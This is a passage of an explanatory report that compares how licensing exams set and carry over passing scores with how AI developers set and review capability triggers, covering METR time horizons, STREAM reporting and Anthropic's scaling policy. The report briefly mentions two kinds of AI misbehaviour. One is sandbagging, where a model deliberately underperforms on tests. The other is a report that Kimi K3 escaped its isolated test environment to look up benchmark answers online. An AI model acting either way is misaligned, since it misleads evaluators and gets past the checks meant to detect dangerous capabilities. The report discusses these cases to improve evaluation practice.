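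It calls for documents that explain the change, analyses such as the correlation between old and new scores, and expert opinion on whether performance at the cut still matches the description. The mix depends on the change. A state that shortens a test but keeps its content in the same proportions may need little expert judgment, while a state that drops a performance task needs a good deal of all three.

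### The SAT in 1995: new numbers for the same performance

A change of scale, such as the SAT's in 1995, does not by itself put a cut score in doubt. The College Board had set the SAT's verbal scale in 1941 so that that year's candidates averaged 500. By the early 1990s, a far larger and more varied population took the test, and its averages were in the 420s for verbal and the 470s for mathematics. Many people still assumed that 500 was average, and a student with equal scores on the two sections ranked much higher in verbal.

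In April 1995 the College Board recentered both sections of the SAT so that students who graduated in 1990 would have averaged about 500 on each. An old score of 500 became 580 in verbal and 520 in mathematics. A college that required 500 in verbal had to start requiring 580 to keep the same standard. If it had left its rule at 500, it would have admitted students with old scores as low as about 420.

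Recentering changed the score scale but left candidates in the same order. The same answers from the class of 1995 averaged 428 in verbal on the old scale and 504 on the new one. Critics accused the College Board of disguising a decline in achievement. Anyone could undo the change with the published conversion table, but people who compared scores from different years without it would have seen a large improvement that had not happened.

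The 1990 graduates' scores determined which new number each old score received. The conversion applied to every candidate by definition, so unlike an estimate of how two tests relate, it could not be right for one group and wrong for another. It did lose some information at the top, where several old verbal scores became 800, so a college with a cut score in that range could not convert it exactly. The College Board had introduced a revised test a year earlier, in March 1994, but kept reporting scores on the old scale until the recentering, which made it easier to distinguish the effects of the new questions from those of the new scale.

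### The NCLEX in 2023: new questions on the old scale

NCSBN did the opposite with its nursing examinations in April 2023. It added case studies in which candidates make a series of clinical judgments about a patient, and began giving partial credit for some answers. It kept the logit scale and, after its regular review, left the registered-nurse cut at 0.00. The pass rate for first-time candidates educated in the United States rose from 79.9% in 2022 to 88.6% in 2023.

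That rise is far too large to be due to chance. If ability is normally distributed, either average ability rose by about 0.37 standard deviations, the ability that 0.00 represents fell by that much, or some combination of the two occurred. The unchanged cut score doesn't show which happened, because 0.00 represents the same ability as before only if NCSBN placed the new questions accurately on the old scale.

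A placement error could occur if candidates make less effort in the unscored trials that programs usually use to estimate the difficulty of new questions. The questions would then look harder than they are, and later candidates would get too much credit for answering them correctly. Suppose new questions make up a fifth of the test and their difficulty estimates are 0.3 logits too high. Candidates' measured ability would then rise by about 0.06 logits, almost as much as NCSBN raised the cut in 2004. Even if the standard deviation of ability is only half a logit, this error would explain only about a third of the rise in the pass rate.

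The year 2022 is also a poor baseline. The pass rate was about 88% in 2019 and fell in each of the next three years, a period that included the pandemic and its disruption of clinical training. In 2023 it returned to its earlier level. Schools had also known for years that the redesign was coming and had prepared their students for it. The higher pass rate is deserved if that preparation improved students' clinical judgment, but not if it only made them familiar with the question format.

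The annual figures also obscure the effect of the redesign because candidates who tested from January to March 2023 took the old version. The rate can change a lot without a redesign, as it did in 2025.

Better evidence would come from questions in the old style that NCSBN used both before and after April 2023. If the 2023 candidates did about 0.37 standard deviations better on those questions too, the population had probably improved. If they did no better, the apparent improvement came from the new questions or from how NCSBN scored them. A bridge study that randomly assigned some 2023 candidates to the old version would have provided clearer evidence, but NCSBN would have had to license people under two different tests at once.

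### The NextGen bar exam: how NCBE chose a passing range

Most US states license lawyers using the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. Its replacement, the NextGen UBE, debuted in July 2026. According to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), 2,640 people completed it.

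The new exam has 120 multiple-choice questions, six sets of mixed questions about a client's situation, and three longer tasks such as drafting a memo. It tests practical skills more directly than the old one. According to NCBE's *The NextGen UBE* (2026), graders now score written answers against a fixed list of points instead of relative to one another, as they did before.

NCBE gave a full prototype in October 2024 to more than 2,000 people who had taken a real bar exam that July. It used their results to set a scale from 500 to 750, with a mean of 625 and a standard deviation of 35. Chen, Wang and Kane (2025) explain that NCBE wanted scores that nobody could confuse with those of its existing exams. Judith Gundersen, NCBE's president, wrote in a sidebar to a reprint of Albanese (2017) that a new scale requires new passing scores. The SAT example suggests instead that the new scale alone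 required only a conversion, and that the old passing scores were in doubt because the content had changed.

A panel met in May 2025 to set the standard. Schwartz (2025) reports that 84 lawyers, judges, law teachers and bar officials took part over three days:

1. They used the Angoff method on the multiple-choice questions.
2. They read real answers to the written questions and picked two for each that a barely qualified candidate might have written. If graders had given those answers a 3 and a 4, the threshold for that question fell between the two scores.
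3. They used the Hofstee method to check that the resulting pass rate was reasonable.

Schwartz says the three methods agreed closely. Separately, NCBE used equipercentile linking to build a concordance from the scores of people who took both the July 2024 exam and the prototype, and estimated the pass rate at each possible cut.

NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) combined all this into a recommended range of 610 to 620. The new range matches the old range of 260 to 270 point for point, so 260 becomes 610 and 266 becomes 616. NCBE's *Recommended Passing Score Range for the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination (NextGen UBE)* (2025) states that this mapping is not a statistical concordance, because it also reflects the panel's results and policy considerations.

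The mapping therefore combines a new standard with a link to the old one, so its exact meaning is unclear. The panel judged one hypothetical barely qualified lawyer, so its work cannot explain why that lawyer should need 610 in Missouri and 620 in Ohio. The difference comes from the states' old passing scores. In the prototype sample, 65.5% would have passed at 610 and 52.9% at 620. The 10-point gap is smaller than the typical error in one person's score, about 11.5 points. A candidate whose long-run average is exactly 610 would pass about half the time in Missouri and about 19% of the time in Ohio.

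### A second sample and a different link

In January 2026 NCBE gave the new exam to another 1,512 people, all of whom had taken the old exam the previous July. They averaged 617.5, 7.5 points below the prototype average. The concordance also shifted, so each old score in the recommended range matched a lower new score than before. At a cut of 610, 61.0% of the new sample would have passed. A pass rate of 65.5% would have required a cut of about 607.

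NCBE attributed the shift to differences in engagement on an exam that did not count, rather than to a change in the scale. Response times support this explanation. The typical time fell from 18 minutes to 4 on a drafting set, and from 20 minutes to less than 13 on a counseling set. The January volunteers had also taken their real exam six months earlier, compared with three months for the prototype group. NCBE kept its recommended range. According to its magazine, The Bar Examiner (2026), it used the January data to validate the range, not to derive it again.

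That was reasonable, since a link based on people who made little effort would have set the cut too low. But the 2024 results did not count for anyone either, and NCBE acknowledges that the prototype's pass rates were generally lower than those on real exams. If low effort distorted the January link, it probably also biased the original link somewhat toward a lenient cut. The panel's work offers some protection, because judging whether a written answer is good enough depends little on how hard the volunteers tried.

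### What the jurisdictions adopted

Each jurisdiction sets its own passing score. The table uses NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores*. Many of the jurisdictions listed have not yet given the new exam.

| New passing score | Mapped old score | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| 610 | 260 | Iowa, Missouri, New Mexico, North Dakota, Washington |
| 612 | 262 | Guam, Palau |
| 614 | 264 | Indiana |
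| 615 | 265 | Northern Mariana Islands, Oregon (July 2026 only) |
| 616 | 266 | Connecticut, District of Columbia, Idaho, Kentucky, Maryland, Virgin Islands |
| 620 | 270 | Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Vermont |

Twenty of these 25 jurisdictions converted their most recent UBE passing score. Illinois set its passing score above 616, the equivalent of its old 266. Oregon's old score of 270 converts to 620, but its supreme court ordered a passing score of 615 for the first sitting only. A score of 617 therefore passed in Oregon in July 2026 but will fail at later sittings.

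### The first results

NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* warns against comparing scores on the two exams. Pass rates can be compared, because the mapping implies that a state that converted its old passing score should pass about the same share of equally able examinees as before. Connecticut, Maryland and Missouri switched exams in July 2026 and used the mapped value of their July 2025 passing score. The comparison group is the six largest jurisdictions that stayed on the old UBE, all with unchanged passing scores. The table combines NCBE's pass rates, weighted by the number of examinees.

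| Jurisdictions | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Maryland, Missouri (new exam in 2026) | 67% | 70% |
| New York, Texas, Illinois, District of Columbia, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania (old exam both years) | 73% | 70% |

Candidates who took the old exam in 2026 seem to have been weaker than those a year earlier. NCBE's *News & Resources* gives the national average on the exam's multiple-choice part as 140.7, down about 1.7 points. If candidates in the three switching states declined similarly, their pass rate should have fallen by three or four percentage points, but it rose by three. A somewhat lenient cut would produce this gap of about seven points.

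Three states are a small basis for that conclusion. The pass rate rose by five points in Connecticut and six in Maryland but fell by two in Missouri. Repeat candidates account for part of the gains. Their pass rate rose from 26% to 40% in Maryland and from 27% to 38% in Connecticut. The old exam exposed the particular weaknesses of many people who failed it, so they might do better on a different exam even if it were equally hard. Candidates who feared the new exam may also have taken the old one in another state.

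The other early adopters provide little further evidence. Oregon and Idaho passed more first-time candidates than in 2025, but both had lowered their standard on the mapped scale. *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (Hill, 2026) reports that equipment problems forced Washington to cancel its July sitting. The state held a makeup exam for 171 people in September and offered other candidates admission without an exam, so its pass rate comes from an unusual group.

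NCBE's *NextGen UBE Decisions by Jurisdiction* shows more states switching in 2027 and 2028, with New York, Texas and Florida among those starting in July 2028. Until then, NCBE can compare the two exams in real use. The most direct evidence would come from people who take the old exam in one state and the new one in another a few months later, since they have reason to try hard on both. But most of them will have failed the first time, so a link between the two exams' scores based on their results might not hold for everyone else.

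## How far the testing methods fit AI capability triggers

Thousands of people took both the old bar exam and its replacement, so the bar examiners could compare the two directly. An AI developer that replaces an evaluation may have only a handful of models to compare the old and new versions with, all of which it built itself. Otherwise its task is much the same. It has a description of a dangerous ability and a score that represents it, and it must find the equivalent score when the questions change.

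| Licensing | AI evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Capability threshold | The threshold describes a danger, not a competence |
| Cut score | Capability trigger | A high score brings restrictions, not a license |
| Test form | Evaluation | The replacement is often deliberately harder |
| Candidates | AI models | Models are few, closely related, and built by the party under test |
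| Testing conditions | Elicitation | The developer often chooses the conditions, which can move the score a lot |

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, for example by giving it software tools, rewording its instructions or allowing more attempts.

Written descriptions of performance fit AI capability triggers best. Like a performance standard, a capability threshold need not contain a score, and it can stay the same when the evaluation changes. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get from a threat to a number. Evaluators identify, in order, the decision the result will inform, who might do what harm, which missing abilities hold those people back, and the level at which those abilities become dangerous.

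Gekker and colleagues give the example of software developers who might attack the critical infrastructure where they work. These people can already program, so the bottleneck is moving from one computer to another inside the network. The threshold could therefore be AI-written code that does this and will probably escape standard security software. A licensing board takes similar steps when it surveys a profession, writes a test plan and convenes a panel. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute after the results arrive does more damage.

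### A rule-out line at 60%

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report evaluations of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. One of its 28 criteria is that developers state which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks the capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

The standard includes an invented sample answer about a multiple-choice test on solving problems in laboratory experiments. The line is 60%, the average score of novices with an undergraduate science education, and the imagined developer registered it in advance with an outside party. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the AI model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill,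 and calls for further testing.

The 60% line is based on how real novices performed, while an Angoff cut depends on experts imagining a borderline test taker. The 60% line also supports a firm conclusion only when a model scores below it. A model that reaches 60% gets more tests, whereas a nurse who reaches the cut score gets a license. A model that scores above the line by chance creates some extra work for the developer, but one that scores below it by chance may be released without safeguards it needs.

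If a model would average 65% over a very large pool of similar questions, it has about a 12% chance of scoring below 60% on a 100-question test and being ruled out. Evaluators can run the model again with no memory of the previous attempt, which no licensing body can do with a candidate, but reruns reduce only part of the error. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, two-thirds of the variance in a single attempt comes from which tasks the evaluators chose, and only adding more tasks can reduce that part.

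The line has sampling error too. If the 60% came from 25 students whose scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the line's standard error is 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2 points assumed earlier for an Angoff panel.

The test's content can also put the cut score in doubt. According to the model answer, about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most misuse would not require. If the developer replaced those questions, the capability threshold would stay the same, but the developer would need a new novice average. A licensing board faces the same problem when it rewrites its test plan even though the work has not changed.

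### Why models are unusual candidates

Equating compares groups of candidates, and even the small-sample methods described earlier used dozens of people per form. A developer may have only five or ten comparable models. Successive versions also share training data and methods, so they are more like students from the same class than a random sample. Running each model a hundred times produces more answers but doesn't increase the number of candidates.

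A developer also has far more control over its models than a school has over its students. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model may reproduce a solution from memory if the task appeared in its training data. A test meant to measure how well a model finds new software flaws then measures only how well it uses known ones. Internet access raises the same problem, because the model can look up a published flaw. Cutting off access makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online, and the isolation may fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, an earlier model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped its isolated test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

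Even without a leak, developers can raise a score by training on similar tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's measurements, most of METR's tasks in one important range of lengths were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which developers were already targeting for commercial reasons. That range had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes raised a model's result considerably.

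Test theory for people also generally assumes that errors are random and so average out over many questions. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, that this assumption fails for current AI systems. Rewording a question, changing its format or altering the settings that control a model's output can shift performance systematically. If a particular format lowers a model's score by 5 points on average, a test of 1,000 questions in that format will have the same 5-point error as a test of 100.

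The incentives run the other way too, which changes which mistakes put the public at risk.

| What happens | Licensing examination | AI capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The test taker has seen the questions | An unqualified person may get a license | A model may get safeguards it does not need |
| The test taker performs below its ability | A qualified person may fail | A dangerous model may go without safeguards |

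Licensing bodies worry about leaks, but they can usually rely on candidates to try hard because candidates want to pass. The exceptions are trials that do not count, such as the one in January 2026 where volunteers rushed through the new bar exam. An AI evaluation is more like those trials than the real exam, because the developer benefits from a low score and often decides how hard to try to get a high one from the model. A model might also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

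For that reason, elicitation needs stricter rules than testing conditions usually do. STREAM asks developers to report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation techniques. McCaslin and colleagues cite the practice of publishing results only for models with safeguards on. Such models can look less dangerous than they will be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

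METR's procedure resembles pretesting in licensing. METR first tries a model on a small set of development tasks, chooses the software that will give the model tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and checks the results for cheating. Keeping the sets separate avoids tuning the test conditions to the scored tasks.

The testing software can still affect results. When METR (2026) moved from its own testing system to another one, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates on the old system. METR's headline estimate of the length of task GPT-4o can handle fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. A developer therefore needs to check a trigger based on results from one system before applying it to results from another.

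### When old questions cannot serve as anchors

Anchor items are informative only if some test takers get them wrong. Under the Rasch model, on a test of 100 equally difficult questions, going from 50 correct answers to 51 raises the estimate of ability by 0.04 logits, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70 logits, ten times as much as NCSBN raised the nursing cut score in 2004. The standard error of the estimate is 0.2 logits at a score of 50 and about 1 logit at 99. For a perfect score, the model gives no finite estimate.

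An evaluation in this state is saturated, and its questions cannot measure how much harder a replacement is. Nursing examinations seldom have this problem because new nurses' ability changes slowly from year to year. But an AI model can go from failing most of an evaluation to passing nearly all of it within one or two releases. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, and its successor, trained on all the available material, solved 90.5%.

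Leaked questions fail as anchors for a different reason. As in licensing, they push the new line too low if the newer test takers have seen them. In AI, that error makes the developer act too early, which burdens the developer but protects the public. If only the older models had seen the questions, the new line would be too high, and a dangerous model could stay under it.

Keeping test tasks secret helps, but a model's answers usually pass through its developer's computers. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it requires the companies hosting the models to retain no data.

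### An invented link between two evaluations

Suppose a developer called Cedar has set its trigger at 60 on evaluation A. Newer models are about to saturate A, so Cedar writes a harder replacement, B, and runs three old models on both. A rival called Maple does the same with three models of its own.

| Models | Scores on A | Scores on B | Score on B that matches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's | 40, 50, 60 | 10, 20, 30 | 30 |
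| Maple's | 40, 50, 60 | 25, 35, 45 | 45 |
| Newer models | all above 95 | 50, 65, 80 | none |

Cedar's models score 30 points lower on B than on A, so its line moves from 60 to 30. Maple's models score only 15 points lower, so its line moves to 45. The two developers used the same evaluations and method but got different lines because the link between A and B lacks population invariance.

If a new model scores 38 on B, Cedar's link makes that equivalent to 68 on A, and the model needs stronger safeguards. Under Maple's link, the same score is equivalent to 53, and the developer can rule out the capability.

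Pooling all six models doesn't solve the problem. Linear equating on the combined data puts the trigger on B at about 41, because the gap between the developers widens the spread of scores there. Cedar's strongest old model, which scored exactly at the trigger on A, would be 11 points below the new one.

Choosing between 30 and 45 requires finding out why the models differ. The better line is 30 if Maple trained its models on material that resembles B, because their scores on B would then overstate the ability that matters. It is 45 if Cedar's training data contained questions from A, because its model's 60 would then overstate what it could do. The scores look the same in both cases, and developers rarely publish their training data.

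Newer models answer almost every question on A correctly, so their scores cannot show which result on B corresponds to 60. Only older models can link A to B, and developers withdraw them. When METR revised its set of tasks, it obtained new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A developer that plans to replace an evaluation should therefore run its old models on the new one before withdrawing them.

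The developer can also set the line on B without using model scores. If the line of 60 came from the average score of novices, as in the STREAM example, the developer can have similar novices take B and use their average, say 35, as the new line. This sets the standard again instead of linking the two evaluations, and it costs more because people have to take the test. But the reason for the line still applies on the new evaluation, and novices' abilities change much more slowly than models' do.

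### What Moonshot's training change did to a score

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model of its size. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material included solved 90.5%.

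The size of the reduction depends on the scale. The uncut version gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, or 17%. If all the tasks are equally difficult, the gain on the logit scale is 2.95 and the cuts removed 0.80, or 27%.

In one sense the score means what it did before, since the test contains the same tasks and the released model solves 81% of them. If a developer had set its trigger at 85%, only the version without the cuts would have reached it. The same result would be acceptable in licensing, where a candidate whose school never taught a topic should score lower on it.

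The training change does weaken links to other tests, which hold only for models with a similar mix of strengths. Constantin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding by AI agents and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. A developer that used coding scores to estimate hacking ability would rate the two models about equal, and would probably overestimate the hacking ability of the one whose training data had been filtered.

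The relative difficulty of the tasks in the hacking test may also have changed. If the removed material taught particular attack techniques, the released model may fail the tasks that depend on them but do as well as before on tasks that need general reasoning about code. Its 81% would then reflect different abilities from the 81% of a weaker model trained on all the material. Comparing the two versions of the released model task by task would show this. An equal loss in logits on every task would suggest a general decline in ability, while a loss on only a few kinds of task would suggest a gap in knowledge.

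Open weights make that gap matter more, because people who download the model can continue its training and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed. A developer can reasonably apply its trigger to the version customers use when the model is closed, but the relevant score for an open model is the one a competent attacker could reach by modifying it. The 90.5% is a useful indication of how high that score might be, and it is above the invented trigger. A developer in Moonshot's position should at least report both scores, and preferably retrain the released version on hacking material and test it again.

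### One scale for changing tests

Item response theory lets licensing programs set a cut score on a difficulty scale instead of on one test, and researchers have tried to do the same for AI.

METR's scale uses time. Contractors with professional experience attempt each task, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. The statistical model then estimates how each AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

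log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length in minutes).

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and it equals 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 4 and β = 0.5, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, and the chance of success on an eight-hour task is about 39%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works on the tasks.

METR uses human completion time to put tasks on a common scale, as licensing exams use anchor items. It can add a task by timing people on it, even if no earlier model has attempted it. The January 2026 revision tested how well this works. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and changed 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The revision changed the measured time horizons of the models below, although the models themselves were unchanged.

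| Model | Horizon, old suite (minutes) | Horizon, revised suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5 would have been below a 150-minute trigger on the old suite and above it on the revised one. Most of the new estimates fell within the old uncertainty ranges, which were wide (68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5). METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. In licensing, this would be like following a slightly different test plan.

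The estimated time for the horizon to double also fell, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports on a further METR update in November 2026, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before that update, close to the 131-day estimate.

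Outside analysts have found the growth rate more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters little for forecasting, because an error that affects all models alike leaves the trend intact. But a capability trigger depends on the horizon itself, and with horizons doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about five months of progress.

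Saturation makes the level even less certain. METR (2026) reported in February that even the revised suite was nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than a year of progress. The choice of statistical method also matters more in this range. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the estimated horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier ones changed less. By May, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

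Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but the human anchor weakens as tasks get longer. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with open-ended ones in which success is a matter of judgment. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Scores on such tasks depend on graders, as scores on bar exam essays do, so they need the same checks that graders apply a constant standard. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

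The time a task takes humans may also not match its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated the curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time from the data, rather than assuming a steady rise. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on held-out data better than METR's method did.

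That finding affects safety margins. A developer might set its trigger at a quarter of the horizon it considers dangerous, to leave time for safeguards. Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability would move a model across the whole margin. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking the curve whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks, because nobody yet knows its shape at those lengths.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses item response theory, but without human time. It combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of ability, so it depends less on any single test. It is also harder to interpret, because its units correspond to nothing outside the index. Jo and Wilson point out that two models that answer the same number of questions correctly can receive different ability estimates, because some questions separate strong models from weak ones better than others. A model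 could therefore meet a trigger set at 60% correct but not one set at an ability level on the index, or the reverse.

Some forecasters have converted scores on the Epoch index into METR horizons for models that METR has not measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with AI companies' own data on real work. At a success rate of 80%, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap probably comes from the tasks, since METR's are self-contained and mostly scored automatically, while real work is messier. The rest may come from applying the conversion to models stronger than those used to derive it. A converted horizon is a concordance, and a developer should not treat it as interchangeable with a horizon that METR measured or one based on the developer's own data on real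 work.

### Fixed comparison points

Some capability thresholds use a baseline from a fixed date, which keeps the standard from moving with the technology. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares the help a model could give a novice seeking a biological or chemical weapon with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic has used 2023 AI models as a comparison point.

Suppose novices using 2021 tools succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 5% of the time, and each new model raises the rate by 4 percentage points. The developer's threshold is a gain of 10 points.

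| Tools | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | | |
| Model 1 | 9% | 4 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 13% | 4 | 8 |
| Model 3 | 17% | 4 | 12 |

Model 3 crosses the threshold when compared with the fixed point, but if each model were compared only with its predecessor, none would cross it, however high the success rate climbed. A long chain of equated forms can hide drift similarly.

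Even if the threshold specifies a date, the measured comparison can drift. To measure what people could do with the tools of 2021, evaluators have to recruit volunteers today and keep them from using AI. But search results now include AI-written pages, and some volunteers have already learned from AI. If this raised the comparison group's success rate from 5% to 9%, Model 3's gain would shrink from 12 points to 8, and the model would fall below the threshold despite being as helpful as before. A developer can limit the problem by measuring the comparison group once, carefully, and reusing the result for as long as the task stays the same.

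AI models from 2023 are easier to preserve, because a developer that keeps a model's files can run it on any new evaluation. But they soon become too weak to be informative. METR puts the time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. It would almost certainly score zero on a suite of day-long tasks, and the comparison would show only that newer models are better.

The main objection to a fixed comparison point is that it ignores the tools people can already get. If a rival has released an open model that raises novices' success rate to 17%, holding back Model 3 protects hardly anyone. But every developer could make this argument by pointing to the others, and then no threshold would ever restrict anyone. The gain over 2021 measures the total danger AI has added, while the gain over current tools measures how much one more release would add. A developer can report both and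 decide beforehand which one its trigger uses.

Even a fixed comparison point may eventually need to change, as the SAT's 1941 reference group did. A developer that changes its comparison year could measure a few models against both the old and new points, so that outsiders can see whether the change alone has moved any model across the threshold.

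## How AI developers and regulators schedule reviews today

A developer that changes its comparison year is reviewing its capability threshold. The policies and laws on capability triggers also cover two more routine activities, and each of the three can have its own schedule:

- Running evaluations again means giving existing tests to a new or improved model, as a licensing body does at every sitting.
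- Replacing evaluations means changing the tests, as a licensing body does when it introduces a new form or a new test plan.
- Reviewing the threshold means asking whether the description of a dangerous ability is still right, as a board does when it reconsiders its performance standard.

A company could test every new model on time and never ask whether its threshold describes the right danger.

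### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic issued the first version in September 2023 and has revised it eight times, explaining most of the revisions in a changelog. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, was still the latest in mid-November.

| Version | Evaluations | Thresholds |
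|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Full round every three months, with tests specified in advance | Initial set |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Interval extended to six months, specified tests dropped | One for AI research added, one for self-replication reduced to a checkpoint |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | One for weapons added, the one for AI research split in two |
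| 2.2, May 2025 | No change | No change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk report every three to six months | Whole policy rewritten |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No change | AI research threshold reworded |
| 3.2, April 2026 | No change | No change |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rules on reports between cycles refined | Novel weapons threshold reworded |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Reports may describe models as of up to 30 days earlier | AI research threshold reworded |

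The extension to six months followed a missed deadline. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit, and that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. It concluded that the short interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Some of the evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. A rushed evaluation can therefore rule out a capability that the model has, so testing less often may be safer if the tests are better.

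Models improve more between tests when the interval is longer. Version 2.0 limited this by also requiring a new round whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The current policy uses ninefold growth in effective compute as its example of a normal year. At that rate, fourfold growth takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress doubled in speed, which the policy equates with 81-fold growth in a year, fourfold growth would take only 3.8 months. Unlike a calendar limit, a limit based on effective compute requires more frequent testing when progress speeds up.

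Anthropic removed another protection in the same revision that doubled the interval between tests. The original policy had called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and a threshold. At ninefold growth a year, that buffer would last almost ten months, long enough to justify a six-month gap between tests. But Anthropic had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and it judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further training would affect a model's results.

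Version 2.0 also freed Anthropic to replace its evaluations. Under the old approach, the company's board would have approved tests in advance. Since October 2024, the company has instead had to argue from whatever evidence it has. Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often to be set in advance. It had already replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation under the old policy, which was unclear about whether that required an amendment.

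The policy therefore has capability thresholds but no fixed capability triggers. Anthropic no longer has to find the equivalent of an old cut score when a test changes, but outsiders are no longer told in advance which result would make the company act. A developer can still set a cutoff before each test, as the STREAM reporting standard recommends, but this policy doesn't require one.

Anthropic's most specific commitment on when to review thresholds came in March 2025. It promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards, so an event would prompt the review, as when a licensing board responds to a new test plan. This commitment replaced a promise to define evaluations for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Anthropic considered the earlier promise needlessly complex because thresholds do not fall naturally into levels.

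Version 3.4 contains no such commitment and sets no date for reviewing the thresholds. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the thresholds are right.

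### What the 2026 rewordings changed

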